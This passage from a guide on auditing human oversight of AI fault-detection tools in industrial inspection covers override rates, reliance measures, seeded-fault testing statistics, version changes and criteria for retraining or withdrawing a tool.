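Missed faults are often discovered late. If software and an inspector both miss a crack in January 2026 and the next inspection is due in January 2028, their result will look correct for two years. A new tool can therefore appear excellent in its first year because nobody has inspected the parts again. The operator should count each fault discovered later as a miss for the inspection that failed to find it, and calculate miss rates only for parts that have since had another thorough inspection.

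### What each measure hides

No single measure gets around these problems, so an operator needs several.

| Measure | What it can show | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether staff ever disagree with the tool | Whether they were right to |
| Correct and incorrect overrides | Whether disagreement helps | Faults that nobody has confirmed or found |
| Checking time | Alerts closed too quickly for a real check | Whether a longer check was any better |
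| Seeded faults | Whether staff find a known fault | Faults that nobody thought to plant |
| Sampled "healthy" items | Unexpected misses | Very rare misses, unless the sample is huge |
| Results after a change | A sudden loss of accuracy | Slow decline, or a problem in a few machines |

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect, but it is also the easiest to misread because it doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. Suppose a tool that sorts parts into faulty and sound is wrong on 40 of 1,000 parts. An inspector who overrides exactly those 40 results gets every part right, while an inspector who instead overrides 40 correct results gets 80 parts wrong, even though both have an override rate of 4%.

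Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to separate good reliance from bad. Many of the newer ones use two measures, which require the person to record a judgement before seeing the tool's answer:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the tool was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
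- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right at first and the tool was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

If an engineer is initially wrong on 30 cases that the tool gets right, and switches to the tool's answer on 24, the first measure is 80%. If the engineer is initially right on 12 cases that the tool gets wrong, and keeps that answer on 9, the second is 75%. Both measures omit cases where the person and the tool initially made the same mistake, so an inspection team could score 100% on both and still miss every crack that the person and the tool both missed at first. Only two of the 22 experiments used people with relevant expertise, so their typical scores may be a poor benchmark for engineers.

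Audits need to cover cases where technicians agreed with the AI as well as cases where they disagreed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring a reason for both, and checking a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. An auditor could take 20 accepted results a month and ask what evidence the technician had looked at. The time technicians spent checking each result can help the auditor choose the 20, but it can't replace the audit. In the Siemens factory, workers with and without heatmaps took almost the same time per image (4.9 and 5.0 seconds), although their balanced accuracy differed by nearly eight percentage points.

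Sampling components that the tool called healthy is the only measure in the table that can find its real, unsuspected misses before they cause trouble, but it is expensive. The low-threshold tool leaves about 9,800 components a week without an alert, of which one is faulty. Checking 500 of them every week would find two or three faults a year and, at 20 minutes each, take nearly 8,700 hours. An operator can find more by sampling one in five of the components just below the threshold and one in 500 of the rest. To estimate total misses, it then has to count each fault from the first group as five and each from the second as 500, so a single fault found in the second group would greatly raise the estimate.

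### How many seeded faults are enough

Seeded faults avoid most of the problems with records because the tester knows the right answer. For inspections, the tester can copy real crack signals into clean scans, as in the ultrasonic training course. In live work, signals should be planted in the data, never in a part. Someone outside the team must keep a list of the planted signals so that no planted result reaches the release paperwork.

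The test should include faults that the tool misses, to measure how many the supervisor catches, and faults that the tool flags, to measure how many correct alerts the supervisor dismisses. As in training, the test also needs plenty of sound parts.

A team that finds all of 60 independent seeded faults could still have a true miss rate of about 5%, at the 95% confidence level. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of finding all n faults is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 4.6% for a 5% miss rate and 60 faults. After a perfect score, the highest plausible miss rate is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 seeded faults if the team misses none, or about 470 if it misses one.

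The seeded faults must be independent, which is a demanding condition. Sixty copies of one crack mostly test whether people recognise that crack. If six inspectors find ten faults each, the combined result helps estimate the team's average miss rate, but an inspector who finds all ten could still have a miss rate of up to 26%. Staff may also search harder once they suspect a test, and real cracks may be fainter than planted ones. At five seeded faults a month, a plant needs a year to reach 60 and five years to reach 300, and it may replace the tool before the longer test ends.

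Comparing the pair with the tool alone takes even more cases. In the worked example, the supervisor adds only 15 misses per 1,000 faults, so a test would need about 2,600 faults to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few operators will ever have that many. A smaller test can still reveal a serious problem, such as a supervisor who dismisses 20% of correct alerts.

### After the tool or the equipment changes

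A good test result applies only to the tool, people and equipment tested. Suppose an old program misses 10% of cracks, mostly at dents, and inspectors who know this catch 60% of its misses. Together, the program and inspectors miss 4% of cracks. A new version misses only 6%, but in different places, and the inspectors keep checking the dents. If they now catch only 10% of its misses, 5.4% of cracks go undetected, so the inspection has become worse even though the vendor can truthfully report that the program has improved.

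Running both versions on the same data for a few weeks would show where they disagree, and engineers can inspect those places first. The operator should repeat the seeded-fault test before relying on the new version, and again after fitting a new type of bearing, moving a sensor or changing how hard the machines run. It should count results from the changed machines separately, since poor results from 20 new pumps could go unnoticed in an average over 400.

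### When to retrain, reset or withdraw the tool

Gaube and colleagues list possible responses when oversight reveals a problem: retraining the model, limiting where people use it, suspending it and reporting to the vendor. They do not set numerical limits for maintenance tools, so an operator should choose its own limits before testing starts. People find it easier to explain away a bad result if they choose the limits after seeing it.

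| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Errors cluster in one type of machine, fault or operating condition, and the sensors work | Retrain the model, or rewrite the rules if it uses fixed ones; until then, inspect that group without relying on the tool |
| Scores still separate faulty parts from sound ones, but missed faults sit just below the threshold | Lower the threshold, after checking that staff can handle the extra alerts |
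| Alerts outnumber the hours available to check them | Add staff or rank the alerts; raise the threshold only if a test on past failures shows that the extra misses are tolerable |
| Staff dismiss seeded faults that the tool flagged | Change the display, workload or rules for clearing alerts, since retraining the model would not help |
| The tool misses a dangerous fault it was meant to detect, and nobody can explain why | Withdraw it for that fault |
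| Invalid or missing data appear as a healthy result | Withdraw it until the display shows the gap |

A limit on the number of missed seeded faults can allow for bad luck. A team with a true miss rate of 1% would miss three or more out of 60 only about 2% of the time, so three misses are a good reason to stop and investigate. A missed real fault in a critical part needs an investigation the first time it happens.

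Withdrawing the tool means restoring the inspections it replaced, so a plant should keep the staff and procedures to do that. The plant must also reinspect the parts the tool has classified as healthy since its last successful test, starting with those whose failure could kill someone.
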